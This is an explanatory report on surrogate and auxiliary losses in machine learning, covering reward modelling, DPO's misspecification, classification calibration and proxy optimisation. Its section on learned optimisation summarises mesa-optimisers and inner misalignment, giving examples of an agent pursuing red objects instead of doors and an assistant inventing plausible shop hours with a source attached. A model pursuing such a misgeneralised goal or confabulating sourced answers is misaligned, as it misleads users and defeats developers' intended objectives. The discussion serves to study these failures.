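# Auxiliary and surrogate training objectives, and how they change what a learned system optimises

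## What is meant by the objective of a trained system

A surrogate loss is a quantity that engineers train a machine-learning system on in place of what they actually want. An auxiliary loss is an additional quantity that they include because it helps the system learn. Both are common, mostly because trustworthy measurements of what engineers want are scarce, and because a training algorithm often cannot optimise for it directly even when someone can measure it. As a result, it is no longer obvious what the system optimises. This difficulty is partly a real, unsolved problem and partly just a matter of vocabulary, because "objective" has at least four meanings and people switch between them.

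Suppose a company is building an assistant that answers questions in writing. The designers want correct and useful answers. This is the target, which is what the designers want the system to do well, whether or not anyone can measure it. They have four hundred trusted ratings. For each rating, an expert compared two answers to the same question and marked the better one. They also have a vast amount of unrated internet text.

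The company is imaginary, but OpenAI used this recipe to build InstructGPT, an early assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined rankings by about 40 contractors with the kind of unrated text used to train the underlying language model, GPT-3. The rankings covered some 33,000 prompts, whereas the imaginary company has four hundred pairs.

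### From a loss to a policy

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues) compares them to knobs. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does with given parameter values. Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

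The developers' first job is to turn four hundred ratings into something that can grade any answer at all. They train a network, the reward model, which takes a question x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). On each rated pair its loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) )

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the better answer is 2 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13; if it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Ouyang and colleagues used this loss, averaged over all the pairs in each ranking.

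Why not simply count the pairs that the model puts in the wrong order? Because a tiny turn of one knob almost never flips a pair, so the count stays flat and gradient descent gets no direction from it. The smooth loss supplies a direction everywhere. Zhang and colleagues give error rates as their example of an objective that is hard to optimise directly, and say that practitioners commonly optimise a surrogate instead. (Lowering the surrogate also lowers the error rate only under certain conditions.)

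The developers next train the assistant itself, which is a policy, meaning a rule by which a system picks what to do. Here the rule is a probability distribution over possible answers. A reward is a number that grades what the policy did, in this case the reward model's score. The developers let the policy generate answers, score them, and adjust the parameters so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more probable. The reward affects the assistant only through these adjustments. When a customer asks a question a month later, the parameters produce the answer and the reward is not used.

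### The combined objective

Four hundred ratings are not many, so the developers add terms. The general form is

L = L_main + Σ λ_k L_k

L is the training objective. L_main is the main loss, the term meant to represent the target, and each L_k is an added term with weight λ_k. For the assistant, L_main is the negative of the average reward, since training minimises L. L_1 measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. L_2 is the loss on predicting the next word of the unrated text.

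Ouyang and colleagues wrote theirs as a quantity to maximise:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(text) ]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β and γ are weights. E is an average, taken over prompts and the policy's answers where it first appears and over the pretraining text where it appears again. The part with β is a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for departing from the reference. Ouyang and colleagues included it because a policy optimised hard enough against a learned score starts to exploit the score's mistakes. They added the pretraining text term because without it the assistant did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

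The weights on the loss terms can determine which model has the lowest total loss, even when the data and the terms stay the same. Suppose one setting of the parameters has a main loss of 0.30 and a text loss of 3.0, and another has 0.35 and 2.0. With a weight of λ = 0.01 on the text loss, the first setting has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.37. With λ = 0.1, the second has the lower total, 0.55 against 0.60.

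The terms can also affect the same parameters inside the network. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each term contributes to the update of every parameter it depends on, in proportion to its weight in the sum. Internal features that several losses train at once are called a shared representation. Through these features, a loss on unrated text can change how the assistant answers a question.

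### Surrogates, auxiliary losses, auxiliary rewards and regularisers

A surrogate loss replaces the target. The assistant has several layers of surrogates. The smooth loss stands in for the count of misordered pairs, the learned score stands in for the experts, and the experts stand in for the customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the last of these substitutions, writing that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. A loss is called "main" for its place in the sum and "surrogate" for its relation to the target, so one loss can be both, and a main loss very often is.

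An auxiliary loss leaves the main loss where it is and sits beside it; nobody wants it for its own sake. A clean case is UNREAL, an agent for video games and 3D mazes from Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. It minimises

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_Q + λ_RP L_RP

L_A3C is an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss for the policy that plays. The next term further trains the network, on replayed experience, to estimate future reward. The sum of L_Q terms trains separate policies to change the pixels in each patch of the screen as much as possible, and L_RP trains the network to predict the reward in the next frame. The pixel-changing policies share much of their network with the playing policy, but the agent never acts on them.

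Jaderberg and colleagues call the change in pixels an "auxiliary reward", which can be confusing. In the stricter sense, an auxiliary reward is a bonus or penalty within the reward that the acting policy learns to maximise, but UNREAL's playing policy receives no reward for changing pixels. For that policy, the pixel term is an auxiliary loss that acts through the shared features. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that too large a pixel loss could still bias those features and so indirectly draw the agent towards scenes that change at random.

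The assistant's KL penalty, by contrast, is an auxiliary reward in the strict sense. If β is 0.2 and the policy now gives an answer eight times the probability that the reference did, the penalty is 0.2 times the natural logarithm of 8 (about 2.08), or 0.42. An answer that the reward model scores at 2.0 then has a total reward of 1.58. A second answer, scored at 1.8, whose probability has not changed, keeps the full 1.8. The second answer therefore has the higher total reward, although the reward model ranks the first one higher. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which follows the InstructGPT procedure, puts the KL penalty in the reward, token by token, and the text loss in the overall training loss, with its own coefficient.

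A regulariser biases training towards some solutions regardless of the data. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, split a loss into an error term, which depends on the labels, and a regularisation term, which may depend on anything except the labels. A penalty on large parameters is the standard example of a regularisation term. The paper also defines regularisation much more broadly, as any supplementary technique meant to make the model generalise better.

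These labels describe different properties of a term, so two of them can apply to the same term. The KL penalty is an auxiliary reward because it is part of what the acting policy maximises. It is also a regulariser because it favours policies near the reference without using any ratings, and *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it this way.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on (1 − α) L_reward + α L_reg, where L_reg is a text-generation loss computed from the same hidden features through a second output. L_reg is an auxiliary loss because it is added to help the reward model learn. Yang, Ding and colleagues call it a regulariser. The version they found most stable raises the probability of the answers that raters chose. Because it uses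 these labels, it meets the wide definition of a regulariser from Kukačka and colleagues but not the narrow one.

### Four answers to "what does it optimise?"

Someone who asks what the finished assistant optimises might mean the target or the training objective L. These can differ even when the developers have thought hard about both. During InstructGPT's training, the labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user. In the final evaluations, they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as their own real concern.

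The other two meanings concern the trained system, not the people who trained it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They give the example of a bottle cap, which is a product of optimisation because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in a bottle, but which does no searching itself. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a network is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. They say that image classifiers are, in general, like the bottle cap.

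Their vocabulary is now widely used. The base optimiser is the training algorithm, and the base objective is the training objective, the criterion used to select among possible models. If the resulting model is itself an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is not written by a programmer but arises during training because it produced good performance on the training data. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the network itself running an optimisation algorithm, and does not imply a second agent inside it.

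The mesa-objective is one kind of internal objective, a goal that the trained system itself represents and pursues. The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues is narrow because it requires explicit search, and they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Whether or not search is required, a system may have no internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues discuss what could happen and how to describe it, and they offer theoretical considerations rather than trained examples.

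The remaining sense of "objective" is the fitted reward, a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. An analyst infers it from behaviour alone, using inverse reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for the idealised version that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Every system has one, because a function that awards 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else always fits. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, so the existence of a fitted reward is no evidence of an internal objective.

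Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the target and the base objective, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The paper illustrates inner alignment with a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

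For the assistant, the four meanings can all refer to different objectives. Suppose the better answer in each of the four hundred pairs also happened to name a source, and a customer now asks when a shop that opened yesterday will close tonight, which the assistant has no way of knowing.

- The target favours "I don't know, try phoning them."
- The training objective favours something else. The reward model never saw a sourced answer lose, so it gives marks for a source, while the KL penalty and the text term favour ordinary, probable wording. A fluent reply with plausible hours and the name of a website does well on all three terms.
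- An analyst who has only the logs notices that the assistant names a source every time, and fits the reward "one point for naming a source". That reward explains everything in the logs. It would also give full marks to a garbled reply that names a source, which the KL penalty would punish.
- Inside, the network might draft several answers and keep whichever most resembles an encyclopaedia entry. On the questions in the logs, those entries always named sources. For the shop it produces a stately paragraph on the history of the street, with no source, and the analyst has to start again.

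Only the last of these, the internal objective, is speculative. The network may run no such search and have no such goal, and may instead answer from many learned habits. The assistant would then have no internal objective, but the target, the training objective and the fitted reward would still differ in the shop example.

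## Surrogate losses that stand in for the target

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and the natural way to judge one is to count its mistakes. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the model usually computes a score f(x) for an input x and predicts the class that matches the score's sign. If y is the correct label, the product α = y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The mistake count adds 1 for a margin of zero or less and 0 for a positive margin, so its graph is a step.

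Gradient descent gets no direction from a step, just as it gets none from the count of misordered pairs in reward modelling. Other algorithms don't offer much of a way out. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that minimising the mistake count on a sample is computationally intractable for many interesting classes of functions. So practitioners swap the step for a convex curve φ(α), one with no dips where the search could get stuck:

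hinge loss: φ(α) = max(0, 1 − α)

logistic loss: φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α))

The hinge loss is 3 for a wrong answer with margin −2 and 0 for a right answer with margin 2. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, and logistic regression uses the logistic loss. The assistant's reward model also uses the logistic loss, with the difference between two answers' scores as the margin.

### What calibration guarantees

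A low surrogate loss is only useful if it brings the mistake count down as well. Take a group of identical inputs that have label +1 with probability η. If the model gives them all the score α, the average surrogate loss is

η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)

Bartlett and colleagues call φ classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from ½, the lowest average loss with a wrong-signed or zero score is strictly higher than the lowest with any score. Their worked example is the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, φ(α) = e^(−α). When η = 0.7, the average loss is lowest at a score of about 0.42, where it is 0.917. The lowest average loss without a positive score is 1, at a score of 0, so minimising the loss gives a score with the right sign.

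They then proved a bound for every scoring function f and every distribution of data:

ψ( R(f) − R* ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

R(f) is the error rate and R* is the lowest error rate that any rule could reach. R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss and R_φ* is its lowest possible value. The bound means that a function whose surrogate loss is close to the minimum has an error rate close to the minimum, and ψ determines how close. The bound is nontrivial exactly when φ is calibrated.

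In a group whose likelier label has probability (1 + θ)/2, a score with the wrong sign raises the error rate by θ. For such a group, ψ(θ) is the lowest average loss achievable with a wrong-signed or zero score minus the lowest achievable with any score. (If this difference isn't convex in θ, ψ is instead the largest convex function beneath it.) For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, and for the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

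Suppose training stops 0.02 above the lowest possible loss. Under the hinge loss, the error rate is then within 0.02 of the best possible. Under the exponential loss, it is only guaranteed to be within 0.20, and cutting the excess loss to a quarter of that, 0.005, just halves the bound to 0.10. Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that this square-root relation near zero holds for smooth margin-based surrogates generally. These bounds describe the worst case, but Bartlett and colleagues show that for any θ, some distribution and some function come arbitrarily close to them.

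### When the model cannot represent every function

The 2006 bound compares f with the best of all measurable functions, which isolates the error due to the surrogate. In practice, training searches a restricted class, such as linear models or networks of a given size, and minimising a calibrated loss over that class can select a function that does worse on the target loss than another in the class.

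Exactly minimising a calibrated surrogate can still produce the worse of two classifiers. For example, a model f(x) = w·x has a single parameter w, and is trained on data where 60% of the examples have x = 1 and label +1, and the rest have x = 10 and label −1. Any positive w gets 40% of the examples wrong, and any negative w gets 60% wrong, so w should be positive. But the hinge loss grows with the size of a mistake, and a positive w makes its mistakes at x = 10, where the scores are ten times larger. The lowest average hinge loss is 0.66, at w = −0.1, which gets 60% of the examples wrong.

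Zhong argues that the older guarantee, known as Bayes-consistency, is simply not relevant for restricted classes, and reports earlier experiments in which losses without it did significantly better than a loss with it. The replacement is an H-consistency bound, where H is the class of models that training can choose from:

R(h) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ( R_φ(h) − R_φ*(H) + M_φ(H) )

R*(H) and R_φ*(H) are now the best values within the class, and Γ is an increasing function that depends on the loss and may depend on the class. The M terms are minimisability gaps. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) defines the gap as the difference between the best expected loss within the class and the expected loss if one could pick the best member of the class separately for each input.

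In the example, choosing w separately for x = 1 and x = 10 would bring the hinge loss to zero, while a single w for both can do no better than 0.66, so the gap is 0.66. Even after perfect training, the bound guarantees only an error rate below 0.66, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The actual rate is 0.60. The 2006 bound gives the same figure here, because w can be chosen to give any single input any score. The newer form shows the source of the problem, and for classes with bounded parameters Γ itself can change. Zhong derives explicit versions for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer.

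The bound is much more useful when the gaps are zero. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) gives one such case, where some model in the class fits the problem perfectly. If a model's surrogate loss is then within ε of the best in the class, the bound limits how far its target loss can be from the best target loss in the class. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) stresses that such bounds cover approximate minimisers, which are all that finite data can provide, whereas plain consistency concerns only the limit.

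### A surrogate that fails with three classes

With three classes a natural-looking surrogate can fail even when the model is free to output any scores at all. The Crammer–Singer hinge loss extends the hinge loss to several classes. The model gives each class a score, and the loss is

max(0, 1 + highest score among the wrong classes − score of the correct class)

Take an input whose correct class is the first with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.3. A classifier that wants few mistakes should answer "first". Start with all scores equal, where the loss is 1 whatever the correct class is, and raise the first score by t. When the first class is correct the loss falls to 1 − t. Otherwise it rises to 1 + t. The expected loss is

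0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t

for t up to 1, and beyond that it keeps climbing. Raising the score of the likeliest class makes the loss worse.

No other arrangement of scores gives a lower expected loss. Suppose the top-scoring class has probability p and its score exceeds the runner-up's by d. The loss is at least 1 − d when that class is correct and at least 1 + d when it isn't, so the expected loss is at least 1 + (1 − 2p)d. Since no class has a probability above 0.4, this bound is smallest at d = 0. The optimum is a three-way tie, so the predicted class depends on how the program breaks ties.

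The formula also shows that the problem disappears when one class has a probability above one half, because 1 − 2p is then negative for that class and a lead lowers the loss. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability above one half unless they tie exactly, so the ordinary hinge loss is safe. With three or more, the failure affects exactly the inputs whose labels are most uncertain. The multi-class logistic loss, which is −log of the probability given to the correct class, avoids this failure because it is minimised only by outputting the true probabilities, here 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

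### When the right loss trains a worse model

A loss with the right optimum may still be a poor one to train on. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this on chest X-rays. Missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than a false alarm, so engineers commonly build that priority into the loss:

loss = −w_y log p_y

Here p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y, and the weight w_y is 99 times as large for pneumonia as for any other class. The alternative is to train on the plain logistic loss, ignoring the priority, and convert the model's probabilities q afterwards:

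p_y = w_y q_y / Σ w_k q_k

With two classes, the conversion turns a 1% chance of pneumonia into 50%, and 5% into 84%. If the probabilities q are correct, the converted ones are those that minimise the weighted loss. A perfect learner would therefore make the same predictions whether it was trained on the weighted loss or had its probabilities converted after ordinary training.

Real networks did not. Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer network five times by each method on 91,324 X-rays with one label each. They repeated the comparison with other diseases, with weights inversely proportional to each class's frequency, and with a vision transformer on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs. They scored both methods on held-out images by the weighted loss (lower is better) and by the weighted value of the final decisions (higher is better).

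| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision value, weighted training | Decision value, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rare classes (X-rays) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
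| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training on the weighted loss gave a worse weighted loss every time than training without weights and converting afterwards. For pneumonia, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower weighted loss (0.755) than the best weighted run (0.796), and infiltration was the only case where the two sets of runs overlapped. Final decisions improved only slightly, and sometimes not at all. The conversion was essential, because without it the pneumonia model trained without weights did worse on the weighted loss than the one trained with them.

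Autor and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a loss determines both the best prediction given what the model has learned about an image and how much the model benefits from learning more. Heavy weighting gives the right prediction for what the model has learned, but it can reduce the benefit of learning more. Once the weighted prediction for pneumonia is near 100%, further information about the image barely changes it.

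A two-class calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 20% chance of pneumonia, the other half have a 40% chance, and the model can't yet tell them apart. Learning to distinguish them lowers the plain loss by 0.024. It lowers the weighted loss by only 0.0016, using weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which keep the 99-to-1 ratio and the same total as two plain weights of 1. But if the chances are 0.5% and 1.5%, the reductions in plain and weighted loss are almost equal, at about 0.0013 and 0.0014 respectively. The paper includes the caveat that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Only 0.3% of the training images show pneumonia, so the explanation depends a good deal on where the patients' probabilities lie.

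A simpler explanation may also be enough. About 200 pneumonia images carry close to a quarter of the total weight in the pneumonia runs, so quirks of those few images could dominate training. Autor and colleagues consider a statistical argument of this kind and reject it because it would predict that plain training wins even without the conversion. That objection doesn't seem decisive, because unconverted probabilities estimate a different quantity and would score badly however well the network had learned. The experiment is stronger evidence for the effect in these tasks than for its cause. Autor and colleagues published it as a working paper without peer review, and earlier work by three of them on pneumonia as a two-class problem found only small effects.

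### Direct preference optimisation as a surrogate

The problem with restricted classes also arises in training language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces InstructGPT's separate reward model and KL-penalised training with a single loss on the human comparisons.

It rests on a piece of algebra. If the policy could be any probability distribution whatever, the best policy under reward r and a KL penalty of weight β would satisfy

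r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

So every policy has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). DPO substitutes it for r in the reward-model loss. The leftover term cancels because it is the same for both answers to a question, so engineers can minimise the resulting loss directly over the policy's parameters.

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of questions and answers, so it can't represent every distribution. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the implicit reward, among those the model can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Each pair of answers is weighted by how often it appears in the data. DPO recovers the true reward regardless of these weights if the model can express it. Otherwise the estimator is misspecified,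 and the resulting policy depends on which pairs the raters saw.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has probability 1/3. Raising θ from there shifts probability from B to A, which has a lower reward, so θ should decrease.

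Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and that they correctly show A ahead by 1 point. The implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by βθ, so DPO sets θ close to 1/β. With β = 10, the probability of A rises to 36.7%, the probability of B, the best answer, falls to 30.1%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. This happens even though the comparisons are accurate, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact. Training on the true reward with the same penalty would have moved θ to about −0.05 and raised the average true reward.

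If the other two pairs appear equally often, θ goes the wrong way only when comparisons of A with C outnumber those of each other pair by more than about 3.6 to one. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in large models.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds a correction δ to the implicit reward of each answer and fits the corrections together with the policy. If the corrections were unrestricted, they could explain all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only reward changes that would not alter where reward-based training moves the policy, at least near the reference policy. In the example, A and B must receive equal corrections. Setting θ = −0.05, with corrections of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, reproduces all three preferences exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result and θ ends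 up where reward-based training would have put it.

In practice, each comparison in the data has two corrections, and a penalty with weight λ approximately enforces the restriction. In this report's terms, the penalty is an auxiliary loss. It is meant to restore the surrogate's optimum to that of the procedure it replaced. The proof covers large β, where the policy stays close to the reference.

Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on three small open models, and AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison they report. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, before preference training. After training on a general preference dataset, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These are benchmark scores and the true reward is unknown, so they are more direct evidence for the method than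 for the diagnosis behind it.

### Proxies that leave something out

The guarantees for classification assume that the training labels come from the same source as the labels that define the target. If a surrogate omits something that people value, as easily happens when developers train on weak labels, these guarantees do not apply.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this case in 2020 with a general model, which the philosopher Sven Neth restates and criticises in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The model describes a state of the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them and rises with each one it includes. Every feature uses limited resources, so only some states are feasible. The first theorem is that if optimisation converges to a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the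 proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, slightly reducing an omitted feature would free resources to increase an included one, which would raise the proxy further.

Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises x alone ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a serious loss if they started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a small improvement if they started at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

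So the first theorem doesn't establish that maximising a proxy does harm. To show harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness: for any level of utility, the states within the budget that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the limits on how low each feature can go. They prove that Compactness holds if and only if, for any proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is an omitted feature such that, if it can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to that level or below and keeps it there. In the example, if beauty could fall to −10, the same optimisation would end with a total of about −5.7.

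Neth objects that Compactness is too weak, because the conclusion depends on how low the omitted features can go, and in a given case they may not go low enough to do harm, as the start from (2, 2) shows. Neth also objects that it is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can still do damage when utility is bounded below. For example, squashing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 violates Compactness but leaves the ranking of states, and so the harm, unchanged.

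He offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value. If it holds, maximising the proxy never reaches the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its lowest value today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lowest is worse than today. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), which matches the outcomes.

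Actual Balance is a better condition, though it comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, because the harm follows from it and the first theorem in one step. The condition must still be shown to hold for a particular proxy. It plausibly holds for a university department that maximises its number of publications and lets their significance fall to nothing. For a reward model, someone would have to identify the omitted feature and show that the current system still has some of it. The results also describe only the end point of optimisation, not how quickly it is reached, so they don't show whether a training run of ordinary length gets far enough to do harm.

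Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy continually so that it always covers the features to which true utility is currently most and least sensitive. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and true utility itself, and that people use proxies because they can't measure all of these. He suggests a more modest policy of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better one. This only requires someone to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, and to be able to stop the optimisation.

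## Why scarce data favours auxiliary losses

The imaginary company has four hundred ratings, while a reward model can have billions of parameters. Many parameter settings fit all four hundred ratings but disagree about other answers, and the main loss gives no reason to prefer one of these settings to another. An auxiliary loss can help by narrowing the set of solutions, because a solution must now also do well on the extra term. It can also train the shared representation on a plentiful signal, which leaves less for the ratings to determine.

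*Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces auxiliary tasks to Suddarth and Kergosien, who presented them in 1990 as hints that made a network learn faster and perform better. In *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018), Liebel and Körner write that extra tasks act as a regulariser because they restrict the parameter settings available to the network.

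### Estimating a single number

The narrowing is easiest to see with one unknown. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a number θ from n noisy measurements, each with variance σ² and with average x̄. She also has a guess a from some other source, which is wrong by d = a − θ. She chooses the value t that minimises

(1/n) Σ (x_i − t)² + λ(t − a)²

The first part is the main loss and the second pulls t towards the guess. Setting the derivative to zero gives

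t = (x̄ + λa) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0 she ignores the guess, and with λ = 1 she takes the midpoint between the guess and the average. The mean squared error of t is

(σ²/n + λ²d²) / (1 + λ)²

Noise in the measurements contributes the σ²/n, and the error in the guess contributes the λ²d². A larger λ reduces the effect of the noise and increases the effect of the guess. The table uses σ² = 4 and d = 1.

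| Measurements n | Error without the guess | Error with λ = 1 | Best λ | Error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.2525 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The guess halves the error when there are four measurements, but at the same weight it makes the error 25 times larger when there are four hundred. The best weight is σ²/(nd²), where n is the number of measurements, σ² is their variance and d is the distance between the guess and the true value. This weight is inversely proportional to n, so a weight chosen for scarce data is too large for plentiful data. With four hundred measurements, even the best weight reduces the error by only 1%.

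This depends on the main loss being an average. If the engineer summed the squared errors instead, the best weight would be σ²/d², or 4, for any number of measurements, because the sum grows with the data and gradually outweighs the auxiliary term, which does not grow. Deep-learning code usually averages, so a developer who gets more data and keeps the old weight makes the mistake in the bottom row.

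Even a bad guess helps if its weight is small enough. A guess that is wrong by 3 reduces the error at n = 4 from 1 to 0.9 with a weight of 1/9, but raises it to 2.5 with a weight of 1. The best weight depends on d, and anyone who knew d would already know θ. Developers can try several weights and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but this uses some of the scarce labels. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, point out that the computation needed for this search grows exponentially with the number of auxiliary tasks, and that the best weights may change during training.

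### Training the features on something plentiful

An auxiliary loss needn't contain a guess about the answer at all. It can help by training features that the main task also uses.

Suppose the company's reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of 1,000 raw measurements of an answer. Four hundred ratings can't determine 1,000 weights. Now suppose the network has already learned, through a loss on unrated text, to condense those measurements into 10 features, and the experts' preferences depend only on these. The ratings then need to determine only 10 weights. If each rating were a numerical score with independent noise, ordinary least squares would predict the rated answers' true scores with an average squared error of 10/400, or 2.5%, of the noise variance.

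However, the 10 features must contain what the experts care about. If the experts also care about a property that is useless for predicting text, the network may have discarded it, and then no number of ratings can recover it from those features. Training on both losses together reduces this problem because the ratings can then change the features too, but four hundred ratings may not change them much.

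An auxiliary loss makes most sense when its labels are easy to obtain. Shamsian and colleagues give the example of segmentation, where the network must assign every pixel of an image to a type of object. People have to label those pixels carefully, whereas depth measurements are available in large quantities.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is often indirect as well as rare. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) describes a medical system with an auxiliary output that predicts a patient's later risk. The gradient of the prediction error goes straight to the shared features. The reward's gradient reaches them only through estimates of future reward, which the system is still learning, and through many steps of working out which decision earned the reward. The paper argues from a one-dimensional sketch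 that the direct route is less noisy. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) notes that auxiliary tasks still supply immediate targets for the representation when there is no reward for long stretches.

### UNREAL

UNREAL, the 2016 agent for games and mazes whose combined loss appeared earlier, is the best-known demonstration. In its Labyrinth mazes, the agent sees only the screen and gets 1 point for an apple and 10 for reaching the goal. Jaderberg and colleagues added three kinds of training to A3C, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains its policy.

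Pixel control trains a separate policy for each cell of a 20 × 20 grid over the middle of the screen, to change the pixels in that cell as much as possible. Large changes on the screen often coincide with important events, so features useful for controlling pixels should help with other tasks.

For reward prediction, the network takes three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Since rewards are rare, Jaderberg and colleagues drew the training examples so that half of them ended in a reward. This skewed sample would bias an estimate of future reward, but the agent uses the predictor only to shape its features, so the skew doesn't bias the policy directly.

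Value replay samples from the agent's last 2,000 steps without favouring any of them, because the agent uses the resulting estimates of future reward.

Across 13 Labyrinth levels, UNREAL's mean score was 87% of an expert human's, compared with 54% for plain A3C, using each agent's three best runs. The median was 92%, compared with 45%. The paper says the mean more than doubled, but only the median did. UNREAL also matched A3C's best performance with about a tenth of the experience. Some of that reduction probably comes from replay rather than the choice of tasks, because all three additions reuse old experience, while plain A3C uses it once.

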